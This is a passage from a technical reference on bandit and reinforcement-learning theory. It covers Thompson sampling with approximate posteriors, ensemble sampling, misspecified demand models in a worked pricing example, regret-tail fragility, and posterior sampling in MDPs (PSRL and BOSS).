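For α above 0, random choices don't help, because the first failure happens even when the posterior is already concentrated on the right arm. In the 2019 simulations, random choices likewise lowered regret for the narrow draws but not for the wide ones. They also helped variational inference on a problem with 50 correlated arms and 3,000 steps. Variational inference there approximates the posterior by independent normal distributions, which makes the approximation too narrow. For two arms with a correlation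 of 0.9, it shrinks each standard deviation from 1 to 0.44.

Phan and colleagues checked the explanation by separating how an agent chooses from how it gathers data. They let each approximation choose arms from a posterior based on data that exact Thompson sampling had collected. Regret fell considerably for the narrow draws and variational inference, so their main problem had been the poor data they collected. Regret barely changed for the wide draws.

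### Limiting both kinds of error

The two constructions no longer work if the approximation must satisfy one budget with α above 1 and another with α below 0. The first budget prevents it from assigning zero probability to anything the posterior gives positive probability. The second prevents it from adding much probability where the posterior has almost none. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) proved in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* that under both budgets, Thompson sampling in a linear bandit keeps its usual regret rate of d^(3/2)·√H, up to logarithmic factors. Each budget can be any finite number and does not have to shrink over time.

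The theorem assumes that the agent starts from a posterior wider than the one Bayes' rule gives, which is a common way to obtain guarantees for a fixed environment. The wide and narrow normal draws above change the width by a constant factor, and such changes fit within both budgets for suitable α. For the lower budget, α can be between −0.05 and 0 if the factor is 4.5, and for the upper budget, it can be between 1 and 1.09 if the factor is 0.3.

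The regret bound can be much larger even when its rate stays the same. The proof requires each draw to be optimistic by a certain margin with some minimum probability, and the bound is roughly proportional to the inverse of that probability. The probability is 0.16 for an exact normal draw, but the theorem guarantees only 0.0084 with a budget of 1 at α = 2, which makes the main term of the bound about 19 times larger.

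In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for success-or-failure rewards and a rule that takes the arm with the highest posterior quantile instead of the highest draw. Limiting both KL divergences gives regret of order √H up to logarithmic factors, but limiting only one does not rule out linear regret.

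### Langevin sampling, with errors that shrink

An approximation can also become more accurate as data arrive. Langevin sampling moves a parameter uphill on the log posterior density and adds random noise at each step. After enough steps, the parameter is approximately a draw from the posterior. Earlier Langevin methods for bandits take several steps toward the new posterior after each reward, using rewards sampled from the stored history.

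Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, need only one step per reward and no history. The agent keeps an estimate θ for each arm. After the arm's Nth reward, it updates θ as follows, where s is a fixed step size:

1. Form a proposal by adding to θ both s times the gradient of the new reward's log-likelihood and normal noise with variance 2s.
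2. Replace θ by (1 − γ)·θ + γ·(proposal), where the weight γ falls like 1/N.

To choose an arm, the agent draws a parameter for each arm from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/(τN), then takes the arm with the highest predicted mean reward under its draw. The constant τ controls how much the agent explores.

Every update introduces new noise, but the falling weight reduces the amount each time, and the gradient step shrinks the errors left over from earlier updates. Wang and colleagues prove that the average squared error of θ is at most a constant divided by N plus an offset. The prior only supplies the starting value of θ, and the proof compares θ with the true parameter, not with an exact posterior.

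In a fixed environment with K arms, the expected regret is at most a constant times √(K·H·log(eH)), plus three times K times the largest gap between an arm and the best one. The theorem requires a correct likelihood with three properties:

- As a function of the parameter, the log-likelihood has a single peak and curves downward at no less than some minimum rate.
- As a function of the reward, it also curves downward at a minimum rate, and every real number is a possible reward.
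- Its gradient changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in the parameter or the reward.

Normal rewards with a known variance qualify, but the clinic's success-or-failure rewards do not.

The guarantee also requires much wider draws than exact Thompson sampling uses. For a single unknown mean and normal rewards with variance 1, the conditions require 1/τ to exceed 256, so the draws have more than 16 times the standard deviation of the exact posterior under a flat prior. For two such arms with a gap of 1, the paper's sharper bound for a known gap is then at least 240,000 over a million decisions.

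In simulations with 10 or 50 arms and 10,000 decisions, the method often had lower regret than exact Thompson sampling and other standard rules. For these runs, Wang and colleagues tuned the step size s and the weight γ, tried every arm several times at the start, and averaged the gradient over recent rewards, which the theorem does not cover. Regret grew almost linearly when there were very few initial tries or very few rewards in the average. Wang and colleagues also warn that a large τ can cause too little exploration.

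### Ensemble sampling

Another method, introduced by Lu and Van Roy in *Ensemble Sampling* (2017), replaces the posterior with a set of M fitted models. Each model starts from its own random draw from the prior. After every decision, the agent updates each model with the observed reward plus a different random error. For the next decision, it picks one model at random and takes the best action under that model. The added errors keep the models' predictions different where data are scarce, so the spread of the predictions represents the width of the posterior. The method appeals to users of neural networks because it needs only ordinary training.

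A small ensemble may contain no model that favors a given arm. In the two-armed example, the prior gives arm 1 a probability of 0.13 of being better. If models are drawn from this prior, all of them favor arm 2 with probability 0.76 for two models, 0.50 for five, and 0.06 for twenty. The ensemble reuses the same models instead of drawing new ones for each decision, so the omission can persist over many decisions.

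In linear bandits, the ensemble must grow with the number d of unknown weights. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that with at most d/2 models, some environment gives regret of at least H/4 for every H with probability at least one half. In the paper's example, an action can be any vector of length at most 1, so each model's best action points in the direction of its own estimate. The resulting data change the estimates only along directions that the models already span, so an agent with d/2 models leaves at least half of the dimensions unexplored.

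It took nine years to find out how many models are enough. Lu and Van Roy argued in 2017 that a number growing like log H suffices, but Qin and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The proof compares the ensemble with Thompson sampling on the history that the ensemble produced, although Thompson sampling would have collected different data. Phan and colleagues had relied on that proof when they applied random exploration to ensembles. The bound that Qin and colleagues proved requires the number of models to grow in proportion to H to match the rate of exact sampling. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced this number to order d·log H for a slightly modified method, but with a regret bound of order d^(5/2)·√H. Janz and colleagues improved the regret bound to d^(3/2)·√H, the standard rate for Thompson sampling in this setting, while keeping the number of models at the same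 order.

The most recent result, from September 2026, needs fewer still. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, prove the same regret rate with a number of models of order

d·log d + d·log log H.

The agent keeps all its data but replaces the random part of every model whenever the accumulated information in some direction has doubled since the last replacement. The earlier proof had to guarantee that one fixed set of models would include enough optimistic ones in every direction throughout the run. With replacements, each set must meet this condition only until the next replacement. For d = 30 and 10,000 decisions, the agent makes at most 71 replacements.

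Both proofs require that, in every direction, at least a tenth of the models have a random error that is large enough and points the right way. Neither proof shows that the ensemble is close to the posterior. A finite set of models has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous posterior, whichever way the divergence is taken.

Hwang and Oh tested their method with d = 30 and 10,000 decisions. With 178 models, it had about the same regret as the earlier method with 553 and took 30% less time. Both sizes come from formulas with their constants left out. The theorem of Janz and colleagues includes a factor of 2,000, so its guarantee for this problem would require about 1.1 million models.

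## When no candidate model is true: a seller setting prices

The agents in the previous sections had the true environment somewhere in their set of models. Suppose instead that a seller has two models of demand and both are false. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does in the long run in this situation. The seller makes no errors of computation, but its likelihood is wrong, so the H² bound on the effect of a wrong prior does not apply. (Numbers in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

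In their pricing example, the number of units sold at price p is

demand = intercept − slope · p + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 1. The seller has a fixed but wrong belief about the slope, which measures how sensitive buyers are to price. It is unsure about the intercept and considers two values, a high one and a low one. Production costs nothing, so the seller wants to maximize revenue, which is price times demand. Under a model with a given intercept, the best price is the intercept divided by twice the believed slope. The high model therefore recommends a higher price than the low model. In each period the seller charges the best price under a model drawn from its posterior and then observes its sales.

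### Which model the data favor

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the high model against the low one by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to the observed sales. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by the logarithm of that ratio. Its average change at price p is the drift, Δ(p), which can be written with KL divergences:

Δ(p) = KL(true demand at p, low model) − KL(true demand at p, high model).

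If the drift is positive, sales at that price favor the high model on average. If it is negative, they favor the low model. With normal noise of variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the true mean and the predicted one, and the formula simplifies to

Δ(p) = (high prediction − low prediction) · (true mean demand − midpoint of the two predictions).

The sign depends only on which prediction is closer to the truth. A model can gain probability while predicting badly, as long as the other model predicts worse.

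Let π be the posterior probability of the high model. The seller charges the high price with probability π and the low price otherwise, so the expected change in the log-odds is

π · Δ(high price) + (1 − π) · Δ(low price).

The signs of the two drifts determine the long-run behavior. If each price produces data that favor the model under which it is optimal, the log-odds have a balance point where their expected change is zero. Above that point they tend to rise, which makes the high price more likely and pushes them up further, and below it they tend to fall. The seller eventually settles on one model and its price. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming case.

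If both drifts have the same sign, they favor the same model. The total drift grows in proportion to the number of periods, while random variation in sales adds up more slowly, so the posterior converges to that model from any prior that gives both models some probability.

In the self-defeating case, each price produces data that favor the other model. The log-odds therefore tend to decrease when they are above the balance point and increase when they are below it. The seller keeps returning to both prices. Its beliefs never settle, but their distribution converges to the same limit regardless of the starting beliefs.

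The table gives the resulting regret, measured against the better of the two prices. The gap is the difference in mean revenue between them.

| Drift at high price / low price | Long-run behavior | Average regret per period |
|---|---|---|
| Positive / negative | Locks in on one model, with chance deciding which | Zero or the whole gap |
| Same sign | One model wins everywhere | Zero if the winner recommends the better price, otherwise the whole gap |
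| Negative / positive | Alternates forever | The gap times the share of periods at the worse price |

The two-arm summary by Dai and colleagues lists zero regret for a model that wins everywhere, which assumes that the winner recommends the better action. Their formula for larger sets of models drops this assumption. A model that fits better can still recommend a worse price, because fit depends on how well the model predicts sales, while the recommendation depends on which price it predicts will bring in the most revenue.

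If the same price is best under both models, the seller charges it in every period, so its beliefs don't affect revenue. The seller has no regret if that price is actually optimal, and otherwise loses the full gap between the optimal revenue and the revenue at that price in every period.

### A seller who alternates forever

Suppose the intercepts are 12 and 8, the believed slope is 1, and the true slope is 2 with a true intercept of 15. The high model recommends a price of 12/2 = 6 and the low model a price of 8/2 = 4. (This example and the next one are this reference's arithmetic, applied to the formulas of Dai and colleagues.)

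At a price of 6, the seller sells 3 units on average. The high model predicts 6 units and the low model predicts 2, so the data favor the low model, with a drift of 4 · (3 − 4) = −4. At a price of 4, the seller sells 7 units on average. The high model predicts 8 and the low model predicts 4, so the data favor the high model, with a drift of 4 · (7 − 6) = 4.

If a seller with even odds charges 6 and sells exactly 3 units, the odds of the high model are multiplied by e^(−4), and its probability falls to 0.018. The seller then almost certainly charges 4, and selling exactly 7 units brings the odds back to even. Real sales vary, so a single observation can move the log-odds by much more or less than 4, but the average shift toward the model not used to set the price never shrinks.

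The drifts determine the long-run share of each price. Since the log-odds keep returning to the same range, their average change per period must go to zero. If the seller charges 6 in a share s of periods, then −4s + 4(1 − s) = 0, so s = 1/2. Average revenue is 6 · 3 = 18 at a price of 6 and 4 · 7 = 28 at a price of 4. The seller earns 23 per period on average, instead of the 28 it would earn by always charging 4. Its regret is about 5,000 over 1,000 periods, and more data do not reduce the average regret of 5 per period.

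The seller alternates between the two prices because both models underestimate how sensitive buyers are to price. Sales at the high price fall below the high model's prediction, which makes the low intercept look right, and sales at the low price exceed the low model's prediction, which makes the high intercept look right. Dai and colleagues show that alternation is possible in this pricing problem only if the seller underestimates price sensitivity. They trace the idea of endless cycling to Yaw Nyarko, who showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever.

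Underestimating price sensitivity does not always cause alternation. In the next table, only the true intercept changes.

| True intercept | Drift at price 6 / 4 | Long-run price | Revenue at price 6 / 4 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −12 / −4 | 4 | 6 / 20 | 0 |
| 15 | −4 / 4 | 6 and 4 equally often | 18 / 28 | 5 |
| 18 | 8 / 16 | 6 | 36 / 40 | 4 |
| 21 | 20 / 28 | 6 | 54 / 52 | 0 |

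With a true intercept of 18, the high model fits best at every price but leads the seller to choose the worse price. It correctly predicts sales of 6 units at a price of 6, but predicts 8 units at a price of 4, where the seller would sell 10. Once the seller charges only 6, its sales provide no evidence against the model. The high model is a decoy of the kind that Slivkins and colleagues described for greedy choice.

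When the true intercept is 15, the seller would know its average sales to within about 0.1 units after a hundred periods at each price, and neither average (3 or 7) matches either model's prediction. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so the posterior never shows that both are wrong. A separate check of predictions against average sales would reveal the problem when the intercept is 15, but not when it is 18 and the seller has stopped charging 4.

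### A seller who locks in

Now suppose the seller overestimates price sensitivity and believes the slope is 2 when it is 1. The true intercept is 7.5, and the models' intercepts are still 12 and 8, so the recommended prices are 12/4 = 3 and 8/4 = 2.

At a price of 3, which the high model recommends, the seller sells 4.5 units on average. The high model predicts 6 and the low model predicts 2. Average sales are above the midpoint of 4, so the data favor the high model, with a drift of 4 · 0.5 = 2. At a price of 2, which the low model recommends, the seller sells 5.5 units on average. The high model predicts 8 and the low model predicts 4. Average sales are now below the midpoint of 6, so the data favor the low model, with a drift of 4 · (−0.5) = −2.

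A seller that locks in on the high model charges 3 and earns 13.5 per period, while one that locks in on the low model charges 2 and earns 11. If the seller starts at even odds, each outcome has probability one half, because swapping the two models and reversing the sign of the log-odds leaves the process unchanged. The long-run expected regret of 1.25 per period is therefore an average over the half of sellers that lose nothing and the half that lose 2.5 every period.

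Chance in the early observations determines which model the seller locks in on. The standard deviation of each change in the log-odds is 4, twice the size of the drift, so about three in ten observations at a price of 3 move the seller toward the low model. For other starting beliefs, the probability of locking in on the high model can be found by solving an equation that requires the probability at any log-odds to equal its average after one more observation. This probability generally differs from the balance point, although an appendix of the paper uses the same formula for both. In the symmetric example, both are one half.

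### What other decision rules would change

The drifts depend on the true demand and the two models, while the decision rule determines only how often the agent takes each action at a given belief. Dai and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with the greedy rule, a majority vote over k samples, and a greedy rule that occasionally chooses at random.

Combining more samples does not help the alternating seller. Its share of periods at each price depends only on the drifts, provided the log-odds keep returning. A seller who takes a vote over 11 samples therefore also charges each price half the time and earns the same average revenue of 23.

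Choosing some prices at random can prevent the seller from locking in on the low model. Suppose the seller who overestimates price sensitivity faces a true intercept of 7.9 instead of 7.5. The drifts are then 3.6 at a price of 3 and −0.4 at a price of 2, so Thompson sampling can still lock in on the low model and earn 11.8 per period instead of 14.7. If the seller instead picks one of the two prices at random in a share r of periods and is otherwise greedy, the drift while it believes the low model is −0.4 + 2r. This is positive when r is above 0.2, so the seller eventually abandons the low model. With a true intercept of 7.5, the drift is −2 + 2r, which stays negative unless every choice is random.

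### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists had already studied what learning with false models can converge to. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*), an agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs assign probability only to the models that best fit, in KL divergence, the data the strategy produces.

Both outcomes for the seller who locks in are Berk–Nash equilibria. At a price of 3, the high model fits best, and 3 is the optimal price under that model. At a price of 2, the low model fits best, and 2 is optimal under it. The equilibrium concept alone does not determine which one a seller will reach, but under Thompson sampling each has a definite probability that depends on the starting beliefs.

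For the alternating seller, neither price is an equilibrium, since the other price is optimal under the model that fits best at each one. Dai and colleagues therefore place this case outside the Berk–Nash framework. But if the seller can charge only 6 or 4, there is an equilibrium in which it assigns each model probability one half and charges each price half the time. Both models then fit equally well, and both prices have the same expected revenue under the seller's beliefs. Thompson sampling reproduces these price frequencies, but the seller's beliefs swing widely instead of staying at one half.

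The alternation also depends on having so few models. Suppose the seller also considers a third model with an intercept of 10, under which the best price is 5. At that price, the model predicts 5 units, exactly the true average. At a price of 6, it fits as well as the low model and better than the high one. At a price of 4, it fits as well as the high model and better than the low one. The seller therefore settles on this model and a price of 5, earning revenue of 25. That is more than the 23 it earned while alternating but less than the 28 available at a price of 4. The same equilibrium exists if the seller considers every possible intercept. Dai and colleagues point out that earlier work on this pricing problem found convergence to a stable equilibrium when the seller considers a continuous range of intercepts and always takes the best action under its beliefs.

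### Larger sets of false models

With M candidate models, Dai and colleagues track M − 1 log-odds, each comparing one model with a fixed reference model. Every action has a drift vector, which lists the average change in each log-odds when the agent takes that action. The expected change at any moment is the average of the drift vectors for the models' recommended actions, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities.

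Their analysis then proceeds in steps:

1. Check whether any weighting of the drift vectors gives zero. If none does, there is no balance point, and beliefs move toward the edge of the possible range, where at least one model has almost no probability.
2. If there is a balance point inside the range, check whether the drift leads back to it. One sufficient condition is that the drift points toward the balance point from everywhere else. Another, which is easier to verify, concerns the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the drift vectors and requires the noise to be small relative to the drift. Under either condition, the agent alternates among all M models forever. If the eigenvalues have the opposite sign, some models drop out.
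3. Repeat the analysis with the models that remain.

The agent can settle on a single model or keep alternating among a subset of models, and which of these outcomes occurs can be random. Its average regret goes to zero only if all the surviving models recommend the best action. Dai and colleagues give sufficient but not necessary conditions for these outcomes, so their classification is incomplete and does not rule out more irregular behavior.

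Permanent alternation among all the candidates should be rare when there are many of them. If the entries of the drift vectors are independent random numbers, as likely to be positive as negative, a balance point exists with probability 2^(1−M), which is one half for two models and about 1 in 500 for ten. Real candidate models often share assumptions, as the seller's two models share a slope, so their drifts need not be independent.

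An earlier version of the work, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), focused on false models that fit equally well. It found that beliefs can cycle among these models indefinitely, although Thompson sampling could still choose actions well in its simulations.

### Misjudged reward noise

If the seller assumed the wrong variance for the normal noise, both drifts would change by the same factor and keep their signs, so the long-run outcome would be of the same kind. In an ordinary bandit, however, a wrong noise level can cause large losses even if the agent's prior allows every possible mean reward. An agent that assumes too little noise gives too much weight to its first few rewards, so its draws vary too little.

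The losses come from rare bad runs. Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, showed that typical runs have low regret when the reward model is right. For normal rewards with variance 1, regret over H decisions, divided by log H, converges to the sum of 2/gap over the arms that are not best, where an arm's gap is how far its mean falls below the best arm's. This holds for both Thompson sampling and rules based on upper confidence bounds. For two arms with a gap of 1 and 10,000 decisions, regret is about 18.

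*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) studies the regret tail, which is the probability that regret exceeds a large number x. Its results concern optimized algorithms, whose expected regret grows like log H with the smallest constant possible for an assumed family of reward distributions. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB are two examples. KL-UCB computes, for each arm, the highest mean still consistent with its data, as measured by KL divergence, and picks the arm with the highest such value.

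Fan and Glynn proved that with normal rewards and a correct model, every optimized algorithm has a regret tail of

probability(worse arm chosen more than x times) ≈ 1/x

for two arms, where x can be nearly as large as H. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that approaches 1, so constants are ignored. Such a tail is very heavy. With the constants ignored, an agent making 10,000 decisions has about one chance in 5,000 of spending more than half of them on the worse arm. These runs add little to expected regret but dominate the average of its square, which grows almost in proportion to H.

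A bad run begins when the best arm gives poor rewards on its first few tries. The agent then underestimates it and seldom tries it again. The proof compares the true environment with an imaginary one where the best arm has a much lower mean m, below the other arm's:

1. In the imaginary environment, an optimized algorithm tries this arm only about log H / KL(m, other arm's mean) times. The KL divergence here is between the reward distributions with those means.
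2. In the true environment, the probability of rewards that look as if the mean were m falls exponentially with the number of tries, at a rate of KL(m, true mean) per try.
3. Multiplying the rate by the number of tries gives a probability of about H raised to the power −KL(m, true mean) / KL(m, other arm's mean).

For normal rewards, this ratio of KL divergences is the squared ratio of the distances from m to the two means. It approaches 1 as m falls, which gives a probability of about 1/H. Overestimating the worse arm for the whole run would require bad luck on a number of tries proportional to H, which becomes exponentially less likely as H grows.

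The ratio stays above 1 for success-or-failure rewards, because a cure rate cannot fall below zero. For the clinic's cure rates of 0.6 and 0.9, the ratio is log 0.1 / log 0.4, or about 2.5, so the tail for KL-UCB is about x^(−2.5). No optimized algorithm has a lighter tail. For two treatments with nearly equal cure rates, the tail is again close to 1/x.

### When the assumed variance is too small

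If the agent assumes the wrong variance for normal rewards, the number of tries in step 1 depends on the assumed variance, while the probability in step 2 depends on the true one. The tail for two arms becomes

probability(worse arm chosen more than x times) ≈ x^(−assumed variance / true variance).

If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, the exponent is −1/2. The chance of choosing the worse arm more than 5,000 times is then about 1 in 70, again ignoring constants, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as √H instead of log H. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, regret grows at least about as fast as H^0.75 in expectation.

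Understating the variance even slightly makes regret grow faster than logarithmically in the limit, as Fan and Glynn emphasize, but the difference can take extremely long to matter. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, regret grows as H^0.09, which overtakes log H only after more than 10^17 decisions. An error by a factor of two or more is a practical concern.

Fan and Glynn prove more about KL-UCB than about Thompson sampling:

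| Situation | KL-UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model with normal rewards | Tail of 1/x proved | Tail of 1/x proved |
| Wrong variance for normal rewards | Tail formula proved | Same formula stated in a remark, based on the 2022 limit theorems |
| Other wrong reward distributions | Tail formula proved | No stated result |
| Dependence between successive rewards of an arm | Lower bound or exact formula, depending on the type of dependence | No stated result |

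An agent can have the right variance and still underestimate the risk if it treats dependent rewards as independent, as KL-UCB does. Suppose each reward from an arm equals a constant plus c times the arm's previous reward plus fresh normal noise, with c between 0 and 1. Each bad reward then tends to lower the next one, which makes runs of bad rewards more likely. The tail of KL-UCB's regret distribution is at least as heavy as x raised to the power −(1 − c)/(1 + c). With c = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, so expected regret grows at least about as fast as H^(2/3). In simulations from 2023, the tails for KL-UCB closely followed both this formula and the one for a wrong variance.

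### A safety margin and its price

To fix this, Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Their version of KL-UCB divides the KL divergence by 1 + b, where b is a safety margin chosen by the designer. For normal rewards, this is the same as assuming a variance 1 + b times as large. The tail exponent becomes −(1 + b), or lower for some reward families, and expected regret remains logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the variance originally assumed. A large enough margin also protects against some kinds of dependence between rewards.

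The drawback is that expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b if the original model was right. With b = 1, the agent can tolerate twice the assumed variance, but its regret over 10,000 decisions in the two-arm example rises from about 18 to about 37. Fan and Glynn prove that this increase is unavoidable, since any algorithm with a tail exponent of −(1 + b) or lower throughout a family of environments must have expected regret at least 1 + b times the usual minimum.

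They prove these guarantees only for the modified KL-UCB. Their remark on Thompson sampling implies that overstating the variance of normal rewards makes its tail lighter too, but they do not analyze a repaired version for other reward distributions.

A designer can also avoid assuming a particular shape for the rewards. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) studies a generalization of KL-UCB for broad families, such as all distributions between two known limits. It proves that the algorithm has the smallest possible logarithmic regret for these families, and that the probability of choosing the second-best arm more than x times is at most about 1/x. For rewards that can take only a known, finite set of values, it finds the exact exponent of x in this probability, which matches the lower bound for every optimal algorithm.

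With the wider family, the agent doesn't have to guess the variance, but it still needs correct limits for the rewards. The family also doesn't guarantee a tail lighter than 1/x, so an agent that needs more protection against bad runs still has to accept higher expected regret. Panda and Agrawal leave the corresponding questions about Thompson sampling to future work.

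## Sampling whole environments when actions have delayed effects

An action in an MDP changes the agent's state, which affects the rewards available later. For example, a swimmer who drifts downstream has farther to swim afterwards. The agent therefore needs a policy, which specifies an action for every state and step. Its model must include transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action.

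Suppose the agent goes through K episodes of L steps each, so that it makes H = K·L decisions in an MDP with S states and A actions. (K and S no longer stand for the number of arms and for entropy. Numbers in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

### One draw per episode

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, extends Thompson sampling to MDPs. In each episode, the agent

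1. draws one MDP from its posterior,
2. computes the policy that is best in that MDP,
3. follows this policy until the episode ends, and
4. updates its posterior with the transitions and rewards it saw.

Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000 under the name "Bayesian Dynamic Programming". With one state and episodes of one step, the method is the same as Thompson sampling. The usual prior for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The agent keeps a count for each possible next state and adds 1 to the count of the state it reaches.

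The agent keeps each sampled environment for a whole episode because some plans yield a reward only if completed. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end, and a prize lies at one end with nothing along the way to indicate which. An agent that keeps its sample walks straight to one end, so it knows where the prize is after one episode. An agent that draws a new sample at every step moves left or right at random and reaches an end in only about 5% of 20-step episodes. Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "thrashing". They add that redrawing too rarely also slows learning, because the agent does not use its new data until the next draw.

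### How transition errors grow along an episode

The value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, express the difference between a policy's value in the drawn MDP and its value in the true one as a sum over the L steps. The contribution of each step is the expected value of

(drawn mean reward − true mean reward) + Σ (drawn probability of s′ − true probability of s′) · V(s′),

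where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the reward that the drawn MDP predicts for the rest of the episode from s′. The expectation is over the states that the agent visits in the true MDP, so errors about states it never reaches do not count.

An error in a transition probability matters more early in the episode, because more reward depends on it. Suppose the rewards are right and lie within a range B, and each transition distribution is at most δ from the true one in total variation distance. Step i then contributes at most δ·(L − i)·B, and the whole episode at most

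δ·B·L·(L − 1)/2.

For δ = 0.01 and B = 1, this is 0.45 for a 10-step episode and 49.5 for a 100-step episode. In a bandit, an error of 0.01 in every reward distribution changes the expected total over 100 decisions by at most 1.

For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step on a narrow path until it falls off, which happens with probability 0.01 at each step, and earns nothing afterwards. In the drawn MDP, the probability of falling is zero. The path's true value is 9.6 over 10 steps instead of the predicted 10, and 63 over 100 steps instead of the predicted 100. If a safe route gives a reward of 0.7 per step, the path is still better over 10 steps, so the error does no harm. Over 100 steps, the safe route is worth 70, but the agent still takes the path and earns about 7 less on average.

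### The Bayesian regret of PSRL

If the prior is correct, the drawn MDP and the true one have the same distribution given the data, just as in the proof for bandits. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is then the expected amount by which the chosen policy's value in the drawn MDP exceeds its value in the true MDP, which is the difference described by the formula above.

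Osband and colleagues use it to prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and any correct prior, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most of order

L·S·√(A·H·log(S·A·H)).

The factor L appears because up to L units of future reward can depend on one transition. After an action has been tried N times in a state, the total error in its S transition probabilities is of order √(S/N). Adding these errors over H decisions, spread across S·A combinations of state and action, gives √S · √(S·A·H), or S·√(A·H).

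The constants make the bound very loose. RiverSwim, a standard test problem, has six states in a row and two actions. Swimming left always works, while swimming right against the current often fails but leads to a much larger reward. With episodes of 20 steps and the constant from the proof, the bound for 10,000 steps is about 318,000, although no agent can lose more than 10,000. The bound becomes informative only after about 16 million steps. In simulations from 2013, PSRL lost about 69 over 10,000 steps, while UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most favorable MDP consistent with its data, lost 1,260.

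The RiverSwim agent used a broad prior, and RiverSwim was not drawn from it. Osband and colleagues cover such cases by extending the grain-of-truth argument from bandits to any set of MDPs with positive prior probability.

### An experiment on long chains

In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) tested PSRL on a problem that requires the agent to carry out a long plan. The environment is a chain of N states, and each episode has N steps. The agent starts at the left end and can go left or right. The optimal policy is to always go right, and every other policy has an expected reward of zero. An agent that chooses at random goes right every time with probability 2^(−N), about one in a billion for N = 30.

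N ranged from 2 to 100, and each algorithm ran with ten random seeds for up to ten million episodes. The priors were deliberately uninformative, with a uniform Dirichlet distribution for transitions and a standard normal for mean rewards. Learning time was the number of episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

In these 2017 simulations, PSRL found the optimal policy for every N and every seed. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, while UCRL2's grew roughly as N⁵, so doubling the chain's length multiplied learning time by about 8 for PSRL and 32 for UCRL2. Osband and Van Roy point out that the chains are far from typical draws from the prior, because they chose the chains to be as difficult as possible. PSRL evidently succeeded here even though its broad prior did not resemble the environment.

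They also varied the prior on a chain of ten states. Changing the strength of the transition prior over several orders of magnitude had little effect. Some runs went wrong when the agent assumed rewards were very precise and so updated its beliefs about them too quickly. This is the same kind of error as assuming too small a reward variance in a bandit, and it concerns the likelihood rather than the prior.

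### BOSS: merging several sampled MDPs

An agent can also draw k MDPs and combine them. In a paper that first appeared in 2009, Asmuth and colleagues do this with an algorithm called BOSS ("best of sampled set"), which merges the draws into one MDP with the same states but k·A actions. Each action in the merged MDP pairs an ordinary action with the draw whose transition probabilities apply to it. The agent computes the best policy for the merged MDP and takes only the ordinary action from each pair it selects. It makes new draws whenever it has tried some action in some state a preset number of times, so it redraws at most S·A times.

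The merged MDP is at least as favorable as the best draw in it, and can be far more favorable. Suppose the agent must succeed at ten steps in a row to win a prize of 1, and each step's success probability is 0.5 or 0.9, independently and with equal posterior probability. The plan's average value is 0.7^10, or 0.028, in a single draw and 0.065 in the best of five draws. Merging the five lets the agent use the highest success probability for each step separately, which raises the average to 0.30.

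BOSS needs this optimism to explore. If the agent overestimates a policy, it tries the policy and learns from the disappointment, but if it underestimates one, it may never find out. Asmuth and colleagues prove that with k of order (1/f)·log(1/f), at least one draw is as favorable as the true MDP at a given state, except with probability f. The proof distinguishes two cases:

- If MDPs at least as favorable as the true one have posterior probability f/2 or more, all k draws miss them with probability at most (1 − f/2)^k. For f = 0.1, 59 draws bring this down to 0.05.
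- If their posterior probability is less than f/2, the true MDP is among the most favorable few percent of the posterior. With a correct prior, this happens with probability at most f/2, because the truth is distributed like a draw.

The second case shows the limits of extra sampling. If the prior is too pessimistic, MDPs as good as the true one may have a total posterior probability of only 0.001, and the agent would need about 3,000 draws to include one with 95% probability. If the prior gives them zero probability, no number of draws helps. Asmuth and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a prior that accurately describes how environments arise.

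The theorem sets k on the order of (S²·A/f)·log(S·A/f) to ensure optimism in all states throughout learning. With five states, two actions and f = 0.1, this is about 2,300 draws, ignoring constant factors, whereas most of the 2009 simulations used five draws.

In those simulations, agents spent 1,000 steps on a chain of five states, where the optimal policy earned a reward of 3,677. Each action had its intended effect 80% of the time and the other action's effect otherwise. When the agent's prior correctly assumed that the chance of a slip was the same in all states but might differ between the two actions, BOSS earned 3,651, and a greedy agent that planned with the average model earned 3,257. When the agent had to learn every transition probability separately, BOSS earned 3,003 and the greedy agent 3,078. Strens's single-draw method earned 3,158 in that second case, so merging did not always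 help.

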